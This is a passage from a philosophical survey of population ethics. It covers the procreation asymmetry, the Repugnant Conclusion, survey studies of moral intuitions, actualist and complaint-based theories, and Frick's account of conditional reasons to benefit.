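One could also put a ceiling on welfare. Suppose that nobody's welfare can exceed 100,000 units, that we may create someone only if existing people gain 50,000, and that depriving them of this gain is justified only if the new person gains four times as much. The new person would then need 200,000 units, which is impossible, so the argument cannot start. Adelstein replies that this requires a set of controversial assumptions, and they do seem like a lot to assume to avoid one conclusion.

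Adelstein uses further button cases to argue that the reason to create people is strong. Suppose you have created a child with 50 units of happiness and 49.9 of suffering. You can now spare the child 40 units of suffering by enduring 39 yourself, and he thinks you have most reason to do so. Sequential Desirability then implies that you would also have most reason to press a single button that created a child with 50 units of happiness and 9.9 of suffering, and made you endure 39. In general, creating someone would be worthwhile whenever their net welfare exceeded the welfare you gave up. This conclusion depends on the full-strength principles, and a reader who finds it incredible can take that as a reason to accept only weaker ones.

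### The Repugnant Conclusion

Adelstein acknowledges that his stronger principles seem to lead to a well-known problem. Suppose that ten billion well-off people each give up a tiny amount of welfare to create someone whose life is barely worth living, and the new person gains more than the others lose in total. On these principles, that counts as an improvement. Repeating it enough times turns a small population with wonderful lives into a vast one with lives barely worth living, even though each step counts as an improvement.

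The total view directly implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger possible population whose existence would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Suppose world A has 10 billion people at welfare level 100, and world Z has 2 trillion people at level 1. A contains 1 trillion units of welfare and Z contains 2 trillion, so Z is better on the total view.

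Parfit also showed that we can reach this conclusion without assuming the total view. In world A+, the same 10 billion people as in A live at level 100, and another 10 billion live at level 80. A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds good lives and harms nobody. In world B, 20 billion people live at level 92. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. So B seems better than A, and repeating the process eventually leads to Z. People who think adding happy lives is merely neutral may well accept the step from A to A+, so the argument is a problem for them too.

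Some philosophers accept the conclusion. They argue that our intuitions are unreliable here, because we can't really imagine trillions of people or how small amounts of good add up, and because we picture ourselves living in one of the worlds. We may also misread "barely worth living" as a description of a bad life. Parfit sometimes described lives in Z as containing no goods but muzak and potatoes, and critics have replied that such a life wouldn't be worth living. This misreading may explain some of the repugnance, but it doesn't explain why some people who understand that the lives in Z are good still prefer A.

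Others change the point at which a life starts to add value. On critical level theories, adding a person makes an outcome better only if their welfare exceeds some positive level. If N is the number of people, Q their average welfare and α the critical level, the value of a population is

N × (Q − α).

With α at 5, A is worth 10 billion × 95, or 950 billion, and Z is worth 2 trillion × (−4), or minus 8 trillion, so A is now far better. But the theory also implies that adding a million people who live in torment at level −100 is better than adding 50 million people at level 1, because the tormented lives contribute minus 105 million and the mildly good ones minus 200 million. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it is very hard to accept.

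Critical range theories replace the single level with a neutral range, say from 0 to 10. Adding a life above the range makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Adding a life inside the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Adding a life at level 6 is still better than adding one at level 3, but neither is comparable with adding nobody.

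We can work out what such a theory implies by trying every critical level in the range and accepting only the rankings that hold at all of them. If the level is 0, Z is better than A. If it is 5, A is better than Z. So neither is better, and we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. We also avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, because at level 0 the mildly good lives are a better addition than the tormented ones. But we also can't say that A is better than Z, which many people wanted to say.

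None of these adjustments preserves the asymmetry, because Eve's life is presumably well above any moderate level or range. To deny that adding her is an improvement, we would need a neutral range with no upper limit. Such a range fits the common judgements surprisingly well. On this view, adding Zeke makes the world worse, and having Y is better than having X. Having neither child can't be ranked against having X or having Y, so it isn't worse than either.

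With no upper limit, though, a world full of flourishing people would be no better than an empty one. And if we create someone, no gain to existing people, however large, could make the result an improvement. Adelstein's 70-year gift shows how uncomfortable this second implication is.

### What people judge when asked

Several defences of the asymmetry assume that it is intuitive, while Chappell denies that common sense supports it. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, surveyed Americans on the question, recruiting them through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read about a couple with two children who were unsure whether to conceive a third, then classified several facts as a moral reason for having the child, a moral reason against, or morally irrelevant. One fact was that the child's life would be especially good and happy, and another was that it would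 be especially bad and not worth living.

Of 232 respondents, 74% counted both facts as relevant, and only 12.5% gave the answers that fit the asymmetry. When 186 other people answered on a nine-point scale, the figures were 75% and 15%. In the first group, about 80% counted both facts when they saw the bad life first, and about 68% when they saw the good life first.

Aaron argues that these answers don't isolate the child's happiness. A happy child might delight its parents and siblings, and learning that the child will be happy also removes a worry about illness. Some respondents may have had religious reasons in mind. Happiness might also weaken reasons against having the child without being a reason in favour, but respondents could only express this by calling it a reason in favour.

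In a later experiment, Spears told half of 264 participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, which made no difference to their answers. This addresses the delighted siblings fairly well, but not the dampener. Aaron also notes that when Spears asked about a life at a given step on a ladder from 0 to 10, only about 47% counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child. So the figure of three quarters depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

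Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about the value of outcomes instead of reasons. American participants imagined a world whose inhabitants were all at a neutral level of happiness, or an empty world. They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, who was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The first row below comes from a study with 157 participants and the other two from a study with 369.

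| World before the addition | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, people rated adding a happy person as an improvement. This rating was about as far above the midpoint as the rating for adding an unhappy person was below it, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Caviola and colleagues had expected people to give more weight to the unhappy person.

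Misery did weigh more when participants judged whole populations. In one study, 474 participants said that, on average, about 75% of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world, and they gave a similar answer for the share of happy time within a life. But the study described the happy people as feeling as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured, so the unhappiness was more intense than the happiness. In a study with 278 participants that described mild happiness and mild unhappiness of equal intensity, the average share of happy people required fell to 62%, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. More than a third of these participants thought that 50 or 51% was enough.

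The ratio may be much higher when people imagine creating the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. This is a second-hand report from an organisation with a stake in the question, but the finding fits the idea that people judge an act of creation more severely than an outcome.

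Participants may also have rated adding a happy person favourably because they cared about average happiness. The new person was always far happier than the neutral population, and ratings were highest for an empty world, where one happy person raises the average most, and lowest for a crowded one, where they raise it least. In other studies, participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. When 402 participants chose between happy civilisations of different sizes, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but 1 billion to 10 billion. People who consistently held the total view would not make these judgements. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a commissioned review, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding of symmetry, because he expected people's answers to depend on which populations they could choose between.

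The surveys make it harder to claim that the strict asymmetry is what ordinary people think. They are weaker evidence about procreative duties, because Spears asked about reasons, and Caviola and colleagues asked about better and worse outcomes. Someone could call Eve's existence an improvement while thinking that nobody has to bring it about. A majority also can't show that a moral view is true, and Spears doesn't rest his case on one. In *Reply to Aaron*, he argues that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of principles that have robust intuitive support. One such principle is that a change is an improvement if it is better for some people and worse for none. He notes that his evidence for this intuitive support is his informal experience with population experts.

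## Theories that count only some people's welfare or complaints

Eve's happiness can be a reason to create her only if her welfare counts when you decide whether to press her button. Philosophers have defended the asymmetry with several theories on which it doesn't count. On these theories, called person-affecting, we should make people better off, but "people" includes only those who already exist, those who will exist whatever we choose, or those who actually exist at some time, depending on the theory. Complaint theories are similar, but they are based on who could object to an act rather than whose welfare it would increase.

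### People who exist already or will exist anyway

Presentism counts only the welfare of people who exist at the time of the choice. Neither Eve nor Zeke exists when you decide about their buttons, so Eve's 60 happy years are no reason to press hers, and Zeke's 60 years of suffering are no reason not to press his. Presentism therefore implies the half of the asymmetry about happy lives but not the half about miserable ones. Heyd holds a closely related view and accepts the same consequence.

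In the non-identity case, neither possible child exists when the woman decides when to conceive, so presentism gives her no reason to prefer the happier child. Presentism also gives no weight to future people who are certain to exist. On this view, Parfit's man who leaves broken glass in the woods would have no reason to clear it up for the sake of a child born next year, even if he knew that the child would step on it.

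Necessitarianism handles the broken glass case by counting everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. The child will exist whether or not the man clears up the glass, so the wound counts. But Eve and Zeke exist only if you press their buttons, and X and Y each exist on only one of the woman's options, so it gives the same verdicts about them as presentism. In Pummer's carbon case, the identities of the trillions of later people depend on what we choose, so necessitarianism doesn't count them, and the slight loss to people now alive is enough to rule out the carbon policy.

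Under necessitarianism, whether someone's welfare counts can also depend on an option that nobody takes. Thornley discusses an example in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, taken from Joe Horton, who uses it for another purpose. You can create nobody, create Amy with a barely good life at welfare level 1, or create Amy with a wonderful life at level 100. If only the last two options were open, Amy would exist either way, and necessitarianism would require you to give her the wonderful life. If you can also create nobody, her existence depends on your choice, so her welfare doesn't count and you may create her at level 1. Similarly, if a pregnant woman could end her pregnancy, necessitarianism would give her no reason, for the child's sake, to accept a simple procedure that would make the child much happier.

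Ben Bradley has discussed an asymmetrical form of necessitarianism that counts everyone's misery but only the happiness of people who will exist anyway. This gives both halves of the asymmetry, since Zeke's suffering now counts against creating him and Eve's happiness still doesn't count in favour of creating her. But the rule comes close to restating the asymmetry, and it needs some explanation of why happiness and misery should be treated differently. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, considers a similar restriction to positive value and calls it mysterious.

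The asymmetrical rule doesn't help with the non-identity case either, because X and Y would both be happy. If it counts every bad thing in a life, it can even favour the wrong child. Suppose X would have 30 pleasant years with no pain, while Y would have 70 far better years and one bad toothache. Only the toothache counts, so under this rule the woman should have X. A defender could avoid this by counting only lives that are bad on balance, but the rule would then give no reason to choose Y.

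### Actualism

Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists, including future people and those your own act creates. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) state its rule that an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as that of any alternative. The idea is close to Narveson's early reasoning about actual sufferers. Parfit was among its critics, and Narveson later denied that the permissibility of an act could depend on whether you do it.

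At first sight the rule gives both halves of the asymmetry. If you press Zeke's button, Zeke is actual and pressing it was worse for him, so you acted wrongly. If you don't press Eve's button, there is no actual Eve for whom that was worse, so you did nothing wrong. This assumes that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest that people who doubt this can instead ask which outcome contains the greatest total welfare for those who are actual.

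However, actualism faces the problem that Bykvist raised for Holtug. If you don't press Zeke's button, actualism implies that pressing it would also have been permissible. Elizabeth Harman objected that whether it is wrong to create such a person should not depend on whether anyone does so.

Bykvist's choice between two miserable lives seems to be an even bigger problem for actualism when one life is more miserable than the other. Suppose your only options are to create Ada, who will live through 25 years of agony, or Ben, who will live through 50.

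- If you create Ada, she is actual and Ben is not. Her 25 years count and his 50 do not, so you should have created Ben.
- If you create Ben, his 50 years count and Ada's 25 do not, so you should have created Ada.

Either way you will have acted wrongly, and it is particularly hard to believe that someone who creates Ada ought to have created Ben, who would have suffered twice as long. Spencer calls a permission elusive if you have it only as long as you don't use it. Bykvist and Caspar Hare both pointed out that an agent in this position can know in advance that she will act wrongly, even though a right option is open to her.

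Daniel Cohen has defended actualism by distinguishing objective from subjective wrongness. On his proposal, acts can be objectively wrong to different degrees, and an act is subjectively permissible if it minimizes the expected degree of objective wrongness. Creating Ada is less wrong, if you do it, than creating Ben would be if you did that, so you should create Ada. This gives some guidance, but Campbell and Kaczmarek still find the view troubling because the person who follows this advice knows that her act will be objectively wrong and that the alternative will be objectively permissible.

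Actualism also fails in the non-identity case. If the woman has X, then X is actual, X's life is good for X, and Y doesn't count, so the theory implies that she was required to have X. If she has Y instead, the same reasoning implies that she was required to have Y, so she does nothing wrong whichever child she has.

### The repairs by Hare and Spencer

Hare called the rule above strong actualism and distinguished it from weak actualism. Weak actualism evaluates each option from the standpoint of the people who would exist if you took it. An option is permissible if and only if no alternative would be better for those people. Campbell and Kaczmarek think the name is misleading, because the verdicts no longer depend on who is actual.

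This removes the instability about Zeke. To decide whether you may press his button, you consider the people who would exist if you did, and Zeke is one of them. Pressing is bad for him, so it is wrong whether or not you do it. You may always leave Eve's button unpressed, since no one who would then exist would be worse off. But weak actualism implies that it is wrong to create Ada and wrong to create Ben, because each would be better off if you created the other, so you have no permissible option. In the non-identity case, the woman may have either child.

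Spencer's stable actualism combines the two tests. An option is stable if it is best both for actual people and for the people who would exist if you took it. If any options are stable, exactly those are permissible. Pressing Zeke's button always fails the second test, so pressing it is wrong whether or not you do it.

Stable actualism differs from Hare's view in the case of Eve. It implies that you do nothing wrong if you don't press her button. But if you do press it, Eve is actual, and not pressing would have been wrong because it would have been worse for her. Spencer concludes that we can have an obligation to create Eve but can never violate it, because we have it only if we fulfil it. In support, he observes that if you create Eve, you should be glad that you did, but if you don't, you have nothing to regret.

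Broome, among others, finds it implausible that what we ought to do could depend on what we do. Spencer replies with a case in which you can adopt one of two children, and would help the second slightly more. If you adopt the first, she is your child, and you may give her a smaller benefit rather than a larger one to a child who isn't yours. So adopting her may be permissible only if you do it. Spencer thinks that permissions of this kind are possible but that elusive ones, which you would lose by acting on them, are not, because a fact can make an act permissible only if it would still hold if you did the act. Permission to create Zeke would be elusive if it depended on leaving him uncreated.

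Spencer draws a parallel with belief. Your evidence might suggest that you would be a good politician, but coming to believe this would itself be evidence that you would be a bad one. Spencer thinks you are not permitted to adopt that belief, even though your evidence currently favours it.

Bykvist objected that you would need to know what you will do before you could work out what you may do, and this objection still applies to some extent. Before you decide about Eve, you can't tell whether leaving her button alone is permissible. But you can tell that it will be permissible if you do it, and Spencer argues that this is all you need. You then have to pick, as a donkey would between two equally good bales of hay.

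The choice between Ada and Ben has no stable option, so Spencer suggests two ways of completing his theory. Hardline actualism adds that unstable options are never permissible, which makes the case a true moral dilemma. Spencer finds this defensible, because either act would be terrible for the only person it affects and good for nobody. Under hierarchical actualism, you must minimise regret when no option is stable. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available outcome for the people who would exist if you took it. If each year of agony counts as one unit, creating Ada has a regret of 25 and creating Ben a regret of 50, so you must create Ada.

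Neither completion gives the common verdict on X and Y, since whichever child the woman has is the one she had to have. Spencer counts this against the person-affecting idea, but he also doubts the common verdict. He splits the choice into two decisions. The woman may decline to have Y, and she may have X. If each is permissible whatever she decides about the other child, it seems that she may have X and not Y. The loss of other options, such as having both children or neither, should not by itself make this wrong.

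Spencer acknowledges that his principles are open to doubt, and the step of combining the permissions looks open to objection. Suppose £100 would save two people if given to one charity and one person if given to another. You may decline to give to the first, since giving would cost you £100, and you may give to the second. But it doesn't clearly follow that you may make your only donation to the second, when the same money would save twice as many people if given to the first. If permissions to give don't always combine, permissions to create might not either.

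### The Parent Trap

All these forms of actualism seem to leave people free not to have children, at least when nobody else's interests are at stake. Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that this freedom disappears when a third option is available. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child she conceived without treatment miserable. Having a child, Pebbles, would meet Wilma's emotional needs even if Pebbles was miserable. Wilma could instead be cured first and have a happy Pebbles, but the cure would be so costly and so hard on her body that she would end up far worse off than if she had stayed childless.

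| Option | Wilma's welfare | Pebbles's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | Never exists |
| Miserable child | 12 | −1 |
| Cure and happy child | 2 | 10 |

Anyone drawn to the asymmetry will think that Wilma may stay childless, but actualism implies otherwise. To see why, we need to add up the welfare of the people who count, and the total depends on whether Pebbles is one of them.

| Who counts | No child | Miserable child | Cure and happy child |
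|---|---|---|---|
| Wilma only | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Wilma and Pebbles | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts. She would have had 12 instead of 10 if she had created a miserable child, so strong actualism implies that she acts wrongly. If she has the miserable child, Pebbles counts as well. Their total is 11, but it would have been 12 with the cure, so she also acts wrongly in this case. If she has the cure and a happy child, the total of 12 is the highest available, so she acts permissibly. She can avoid wrongdoing only by having the happy child, even though this leaves her 8 units worse off than having no child.

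Weak actualism gives the same results, because it tests each option by the people who would exist if Wilma took it. Spencer's view takes one more step. If Wilma has a child, the happy child is the only stable option, so she must choose it. If she stays childless, nothing is stable: the miserable child is best for the only actual person, but it isn't best for the people who would exist if Wilma chose it. On the hardline version, all three options are then wrong. On the hierarchical version, we compare regrets:

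- Staying childless has a regret of 12 − 10 = 2.
- Having a miserable child has a regret of 12 − 11 = 1.
- Having the cure and a happy child has a regret of 12 − 12 = 0.

Wilma must therefore have the happy child on this version too.

Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. Having the miserable child is itself wrong, yet the option of doing so rules out staying childless and leaves a burdensome duty to create someone happy. It is hard to see how we could have such a duty if we generally have no duty to create happy people even when doing so is no burden to us.

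The problem can arise even if the child would not be miserable. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a couple in a poor country who would be happier raising a child than having none. They could instead send the child to live with relatives in a rich country. The child would do much better there, but the couple would miss it badly. If the child would gain more from moving than the couple would lose, actualist theories imply that the couple must have a child and send it away.

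One could reply that Wilma has a prerogative, a permission to give her own welfare more weight than an impartial observer would. Most of us think parents and would-be parents have one, and it would explain why she needn't accept a cure that leaves her so much worse off. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that these actualist theories contain no such permission. They then change the case so that a prerogative couldn't matter. You now decide whether to create Pebbles, your own welfare is not at stake, and Wilma is a stranger whose welfare would be 10, 12 or 2, depending on what you do. The theories still require you to create a happy Pebbles and leave Wilma at 2, which seems no more acceptable than before.

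The changed case also rules out another defence of actualism. In the original case, actualism implies that childless Wilma was wrong to pass up 2 units of her own welfare, and an actualist could reply that morality doesn't require us to do what is best for ourselves. That reply doesn't help when Wilma is a stranger, because you would normally have a reason to give her those 2 units. Your excuse for not doing so is that you could have done it only by creating a miserable child. Actualism gives no weight to this excuse, because on that view the misery of a child you don't create doesn't count.

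Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two new versions of stable actualism that do let Wilma stay childless. One permits every option whenever none is stable. The other relies on the fact that Wilma may not choose the option that makes childlessness look bad, which is having the miserable child. On this version, option A defeats option B if A is best for the people who would exist if you chose B, and B isn't. When no option is stable, it permits only options that are defeated by an option that is itself defeated. Having the miserable child defeats childlessness, but having the happy child defeats having the miserable child, so Wilma may stay childless.

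Both versions fail in a simpler case. Wilma can have no child, or she can have a child whose life is hellish, which would make her own life very slightly better. Neither option is stable, because having the child isn't best for Wilma and the child together, and having no child isn't best for Wilma alone. The first version therefore permits both options. On the second, each option defeats the other, so each is defeated only by an option that is itself defeated, and both are permissible. So on either version, Wilma may create a child with an arbitrarily terrible life for a trivial benefit to herself. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that another version might avoid both problems, but they think its defenders have to produce it.

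Frick suggests that theories that have trouble explaining the asymmetry and the non-identity case together share the deeper mistake of treating welfare as something to promote.

### Letting only existing people complain

Complaint theories explain an act's wrongness by the complaints people could make against it. Zeke could complain that you created him, but Eve could never complain that you didn't create her. Abelard Podgorski's phrase for this is "no ghostly complaints". The underlying idea, as Aaron (2023) puts it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, is that we have a moral reason to avoid complaints but none to promote gratitude, so the fact that Eve would be grateful for her life isn't a reason to create her.

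On the simplest version, a person has a complaint if their life is bad on balance or if they are worse off than they could have been. This handles Zeke and Eve, but not the non-identity case. In Aaron's example, you can create someone who will live 30 happy years or someone else who will live 70 even better ones. If you create the first person, she has no complaint, because her life is good and she would not have existed otherwise. Horton and Michael McDermott both acknowledge that their complaint theories can't explain why you should create the second person.

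Wilma's case is also a problem for the simplest version. She would be worse off childless than with a miserable child, so she has a complaint if she stays childless. If every such complaint made an act wrong, it would be wrong for her not to have the child.

Horton's solution is to count only reasonable complaints. Roughly, your complaint is reasonable only if the alternative you would have preferred would give the people concerned more total welfare and nobody could reasonably complain about it. Wilma's complaint about being childless then fails, because Pebbles could reasonably complain about being miserable when she could have been happy. So Wilma may stay childless or have the happy child, but not the miserable one, as defenders of the asymmetry wanted.

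Thornley argues that Horton's solution has a high price elsewhere. Suppose you have three options:

1. Create Amy at level 1.
2. Create Amy at level 49 and Bobby at level 49.
3. Create Bobby at level 100.

In option 2, Bobby can reasonably complain that he could have been at 100. In option 1, Amy can't reasonably complain that she could have been at 49, because she would be at 49 only in option 2, which is open to Bobby's complaint. Horton's theory therefore permits you to create Amy alone with a barely good life but forbids you to create both of them with much better lives. Thornley calls this an especially acute version of the problem of improvable-life avoidance, since the theory leads us to avoid good lives merely because they could have been better. The same would be true if the two lives in option 2 were far better still, as long as Bobby could have been more than twice as well off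 in option 3.

### Podgorski's tournament

Podgorski (2023) instead compares options in pairs, like players in a tournament. According to Thornley's statement of the theory, these rules settle how strongly people can complain against one option relative to another:

- Someone who exists on both options complains against the one that is worse for her. The strength of the complaint is the difference in her welfare.
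- Someone who exists on only one of them complains against it if her life there is bad, with a strength equal to how bad it is.
- Someone who exists on only one of them and has a good life there provides an answer to other people's complaints against it, with a strength equal to how good her life is.

We then subtract the answers from the complaints, stopping at zero. The option with the weaker remaining complaints defeats the other. This gives both halves of the asymmetry in two-option cases. Not creating Zeke defeats creating him, while in Eve's case neither option defeats the other. Eve's happiness can help justify creating her if doing so would make someone else worse off, but it can never make it wrong not to create her.

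With three or more options, every option may lose to some other, so Podgorski needs a rule for deciding which are permissible. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless another option covers it. One option covers another if it defeats that option and everything that option defeats.

The rules do not change the verdict in the non-identity case. X has no complaint if the woman has X, and Y has none if she has Y, so neither option defeats the other and she may have either child. Podgorski accepts this verdict. His amendment solves the separate problem of how to choose when everyone's complaints conflict.

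Even there it has a cost, which Thornley illustrates with another case:

1. Amy exists at level 100.
2. Amy exists at level 0 and Bobby at level 2.
3. Bobby exists at level 1.

If only the first two options are available, you must choose option 1, because Amy has a complaint of 100 against option 2 and Bobby's good life offsets only 2 of it. When option 3 is added, option 2 defeats it, because Bobby is slightly better off in option 2. Options 1 and 3 don't defeat each other, since nobody exists in both and nobody's life is bad. Option 1 therefore doesn't defeat everything that option 2 defeats, so it no longer covers option 2. Adding option 3, in which Bobby's life is slightly worse, makes it permissible to bring Amy down from 100 to 0.

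Wilma's case has the same structure. Having the miserable child defeats staying childless, because Wilma's complaint of 2 outweighs Pebbles's complaint of 1. Having the happy child defeats having the miserable one, because Pebbles's complaint of 11 outweighs Wilma's complaint of 10. But having the happy child and staying childless don't defeat each other, because Pebbles's welfare of 10 answers Wilma's complaint of 8. Since staying childless defeats nothing, having the miserable child covers it, and nothing covers either option with a child. So on the rules as Thornley states them, Wilma may have the miserable child but may not stay childless.

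Campbell and Kaczmarek count Podgorski's theory among those that avoid the problem they raise. Their test requires that if having the miserable child is wrong, staying childless is permissible. On these rules, the theory passes only because having the miserable child is not wrong. This does little to reassure someone who accepted the asymmetry to protect the freedom not to have children.

### Aaron's unfulfilled potential

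Aaron keeps the idea that morality aims at avoiding something negative, but he does not equate the negative thing with complaints. According to his Less Bad Theory, we have a moral reason to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. What is bad for someone includes the misfortune of unfulfilled potential, which is the extent to which their life as a whole falls short of what it could have been.

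Suppose a five-year-old suffers brain damage in a car accident and is afterwards only as well off as a contented dog. This is a great misfortune for the child, even if she never feels it as one, but the same level of welfare is no great misfortune for the dog. Aaron borrows the example from McMahan.

The theory explains the asymmetry directly. We have a reason not to create Zeke, because his suffering would be bad, but no reason to create Eve, because we have no reason to promote the good, including her happiness. The theory also gives a reason to prefer the life of 70 years to the life of 30. Both may be free of pain, but the person who dies at 30 realises much less of the human potential for welfare. She has no complaint against whoever created her, since she could not have been better off, but her life is more unfortunate than the other person's would have been, and that is a reason not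 to create her.

Elizabeth Harman had offered a related solution. She held that we harm people by putting them in a state worse than the normal healthy state for their species. Aaron's solution covers more cases. If two possible people would both live 50 healthy years, but one would be far happier, Harman's principle gives no reason to choose the happier life, while Aaron's does because the less happy person would leave more potential unfulfilled.

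This only works if a person's potential depends on the kind of being she is. If it depended on the individual, the person who dies at 30 because of an incurable inborn disease might have fulfilled all the potential she ever had. Aaron accepts the kind-based standard, which McMahan has criticised, and defends it with the example of a boy whose inborn disease means he can never be better off than a contented dog. Most of us regard the boy's life as tragic and the dog's as fine, though both have done as well as their own constitutions allow.

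Aaron's view also has difficulty with benefits to existing people. We normally think we have a reason to make people happier, and Aaron can explain this only by saying that it reduces their unfulfilled potential. If human potential has a limit, we would have no reason to give more happy years to someone who had reached it. Aaron finds this defensible for a person who has already lived 150 happy and virtuous years and doesn't mind whether she lives on. But he also offers a version without a limit. This version discounts the levels that human beings are unlikely to reach, because otherwise 150 joyful years and 15 painful ones would fall equally short of an infinite potential. Missing out on a million happy years then hardly counts, though missing out on a decent life is still a serious misfortune.

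On the version without a limit, any potential that Eve leaves unfulfilled is a reason not to create her, and her happiness doesn't count in favor of creating her. However good her life is, it will leave some potential unfulfilled. So, awkwardly, it would be wrong to press her button even though she would never suffer, unless the good in her life can weaken or cancel the reason against creating her without becoming a reason to create her.

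## Theories that make reasons to benefit depend on existence

Frick disagrees with the total view about how welfare counts, whereas person-affecting theories disagree with it about whose welfare counts. He accepts that creating Eve would benefit her, in McMahan's sense that her life would be good for her. He also accepts that we often have strong reasons to benefit people, but he thinks these reasons are conditional, in that we have a reason to make someone's life go well only if she exists at some time. So on his view, the benefit Eve would get from existing is no reason to press her button.

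### Justice and promises

Frick argues against the teleological view of value, on which the right response to anything valuable is to bring about as much of it as possible. If happiness is valuable in this way, it makes no deep difference whether we add to it by cheering up a neighbour or by creating Eve. The underlying principle, which he calls the transfer thesis, is that if there is a reason to increase some value among beings who exist, there is also a reason to increase it by creating new beings who have it.

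The thesis looks wrong for other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create new people only so that they could do the same. If we had reason to create them, the demands of justice would never end, because even a perfectly just society could always add more just citizens. Frick thinks the demands of justice come from the people around us, who can ask us to justify how we treat them. He makes similar claims about liberty, equality, honesty, loyalty and health.

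Promising is a closer parallel because it has both halves of the asymmetry. If you know you won't be able to walk a friend's dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise to, but knowing that you will be able to gives you no reason to promise. A promise gives your friend a claim on you, and your reason to keep it depends on someone having that claim. Frick calls such reasons bearer-dependent, and he thinks our reasons to benefit people are too.

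Frick also objects that total utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers for welfare. We can promote happiness, or even bears, but it is hard to see what it would mean to promote a particular bear, such as Baloo. We love, respect or care for particular individuals instead. Frick concludes that people's welfare matters because people matter, and that total utilitarians mistakenly reverse this explanation.

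### The argument from an absent person

Frick builds a new argument for the half of the asymmetry about happy lives on this idea. Suppose that nobody presses Eve's button. It is then true that Eve is not happy, and the argument is meant to show why this doesn't matter:

1. It matters whether a person has welfare only if, and because, that person matters.
2. A person matters only if, and because, she has moral status, which she has in virtue of her properties.
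3. If Eve never exists, she has no properties, so she has no moral status.
4. So if Eve never exists, it is of no moral concern that she isn't happy.
5. If her happiness were a reason to create her, failing to act on that reason would be of moral concern.
6. So her happiness is no reason to create her.

The argument doesn't depend on which properties give people moral status. Frick thinks people have it because they have a good and can have reasons and choose ends. He paraphrases Jonathan Bennett's remark that we can deplore a situation in which a person lacks happiness, but not one in which no person exists to be happy.

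### The conditional reason

The argument so far gives us no reason to create Eve, but we also need a reason not to create Zeke, who doesn't exist either. Frick finds one by thinking of each person's welfare as setting a standard that applies only to outcomes in which that person exists at some time. He compares this to climbing Everest. You need a working oxygen mask only if you climb, so lacking one is a reason not to climb, but having one is no reason to climb.

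To put this more exactly, let C stand for "I create a person" and W for "I make it the case that her life is at least worth living". Let R(...) mean that I have a moral reason to bring about whatever is in the brackets. Frick's Threshold Requirement is then

R(if C, then W).

I have a reason to ensure that, if I create someone, her life is at least worth living. This conditional is false in only one of three possible outcomes, the one in which I create someone whose life is not worth living.

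| Outcome | "If C, then W" |
|---|---|
| I create someone whose life is worth living | True |
| I create someone whose life is not worth living | False |
| I create nobody | True |

Nebel's account of conditional desires has the same structure, with satisfaction, frustration and cancellation in place of the three outcomes.

Philosophers call this a wide-scope reason, because R governs the whole conditional. A narrow-scope version, "if C, then R(W)", wouldn't work, because I would acquire the reason only by creating the person, so it couldn't count against creating Zeke. And if I created a child with a disease that made a good life impossible, such as Tay-Sachs, I would have a reason to do something I couldn't do.

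The wide-scope reason doesn't by itself imply a plain reason not to create Zeke. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass. But if there is water in the glass, it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it. Frick therefore adds two rules of inference, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan. Both rules start from a reason to bring it about that (if I do p, I do q).

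- If I can no longer avoid doing p, I have a reason to do q.
- If I cannot do q, I have a reason not to do p.

Nothing you could do would make Zeke's life worth living, so the second rule gives you a reason not to press his button. Neither rule gives you a reason to press Eve's, because you comply with the requirement just as fully by not pressing it. Once you have pressed it, you can't undo her creation, and the first rule gives you a reason to make sure her life is worth living.

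The rules are narrow so that we can't always infer a plain reason from the fact that someone has an end. Many philosophers think that practical rationality includes a wide-scope reason to take the necessary means to our ends. If we could always infer a plain reason, a poisoner would have a reason to buy poison. The first rule avoids this because the poisoner can still give up his plan.

### Choosing the happier child

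So far, the theory gives the woman no reason to have Y rather than X, since both lives would be worth living. Frick points out that we can meet a standard to different degrees. If you promised to collect someone from the station at noon, arriving two minutes late might be good enough, but arriving on time would be better. A modern oxygen mask would meet a climber's need better than the kind Edmund Hillary used in 1953. So if a pregnant woman can make X very happy instead of moderately happy, she has a reason to do so, even though X's life would meet the standard either way.

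In the non-identity case there are two standards, one for X's welfare and one for Y's. Frick covers this case with his Selection Requirement. If I am going to create a new person, and could create either of two people whose lives would be worth living, I have a reason to create the one who would have the better life rather than the other.

This reason is merely contrastive, meaning that it favours one option over another without favouring either over doing nothing. The woman has a reason to have Y rather than X, but no reason to have Y rather than no child. Reasons to give ordinary benefits are not merely contrastive. If you can give a small benefit to one existing person or a large one to another, you have a reason to give the large one, but you would also have had a reason to give the small one if it had been the only one available.

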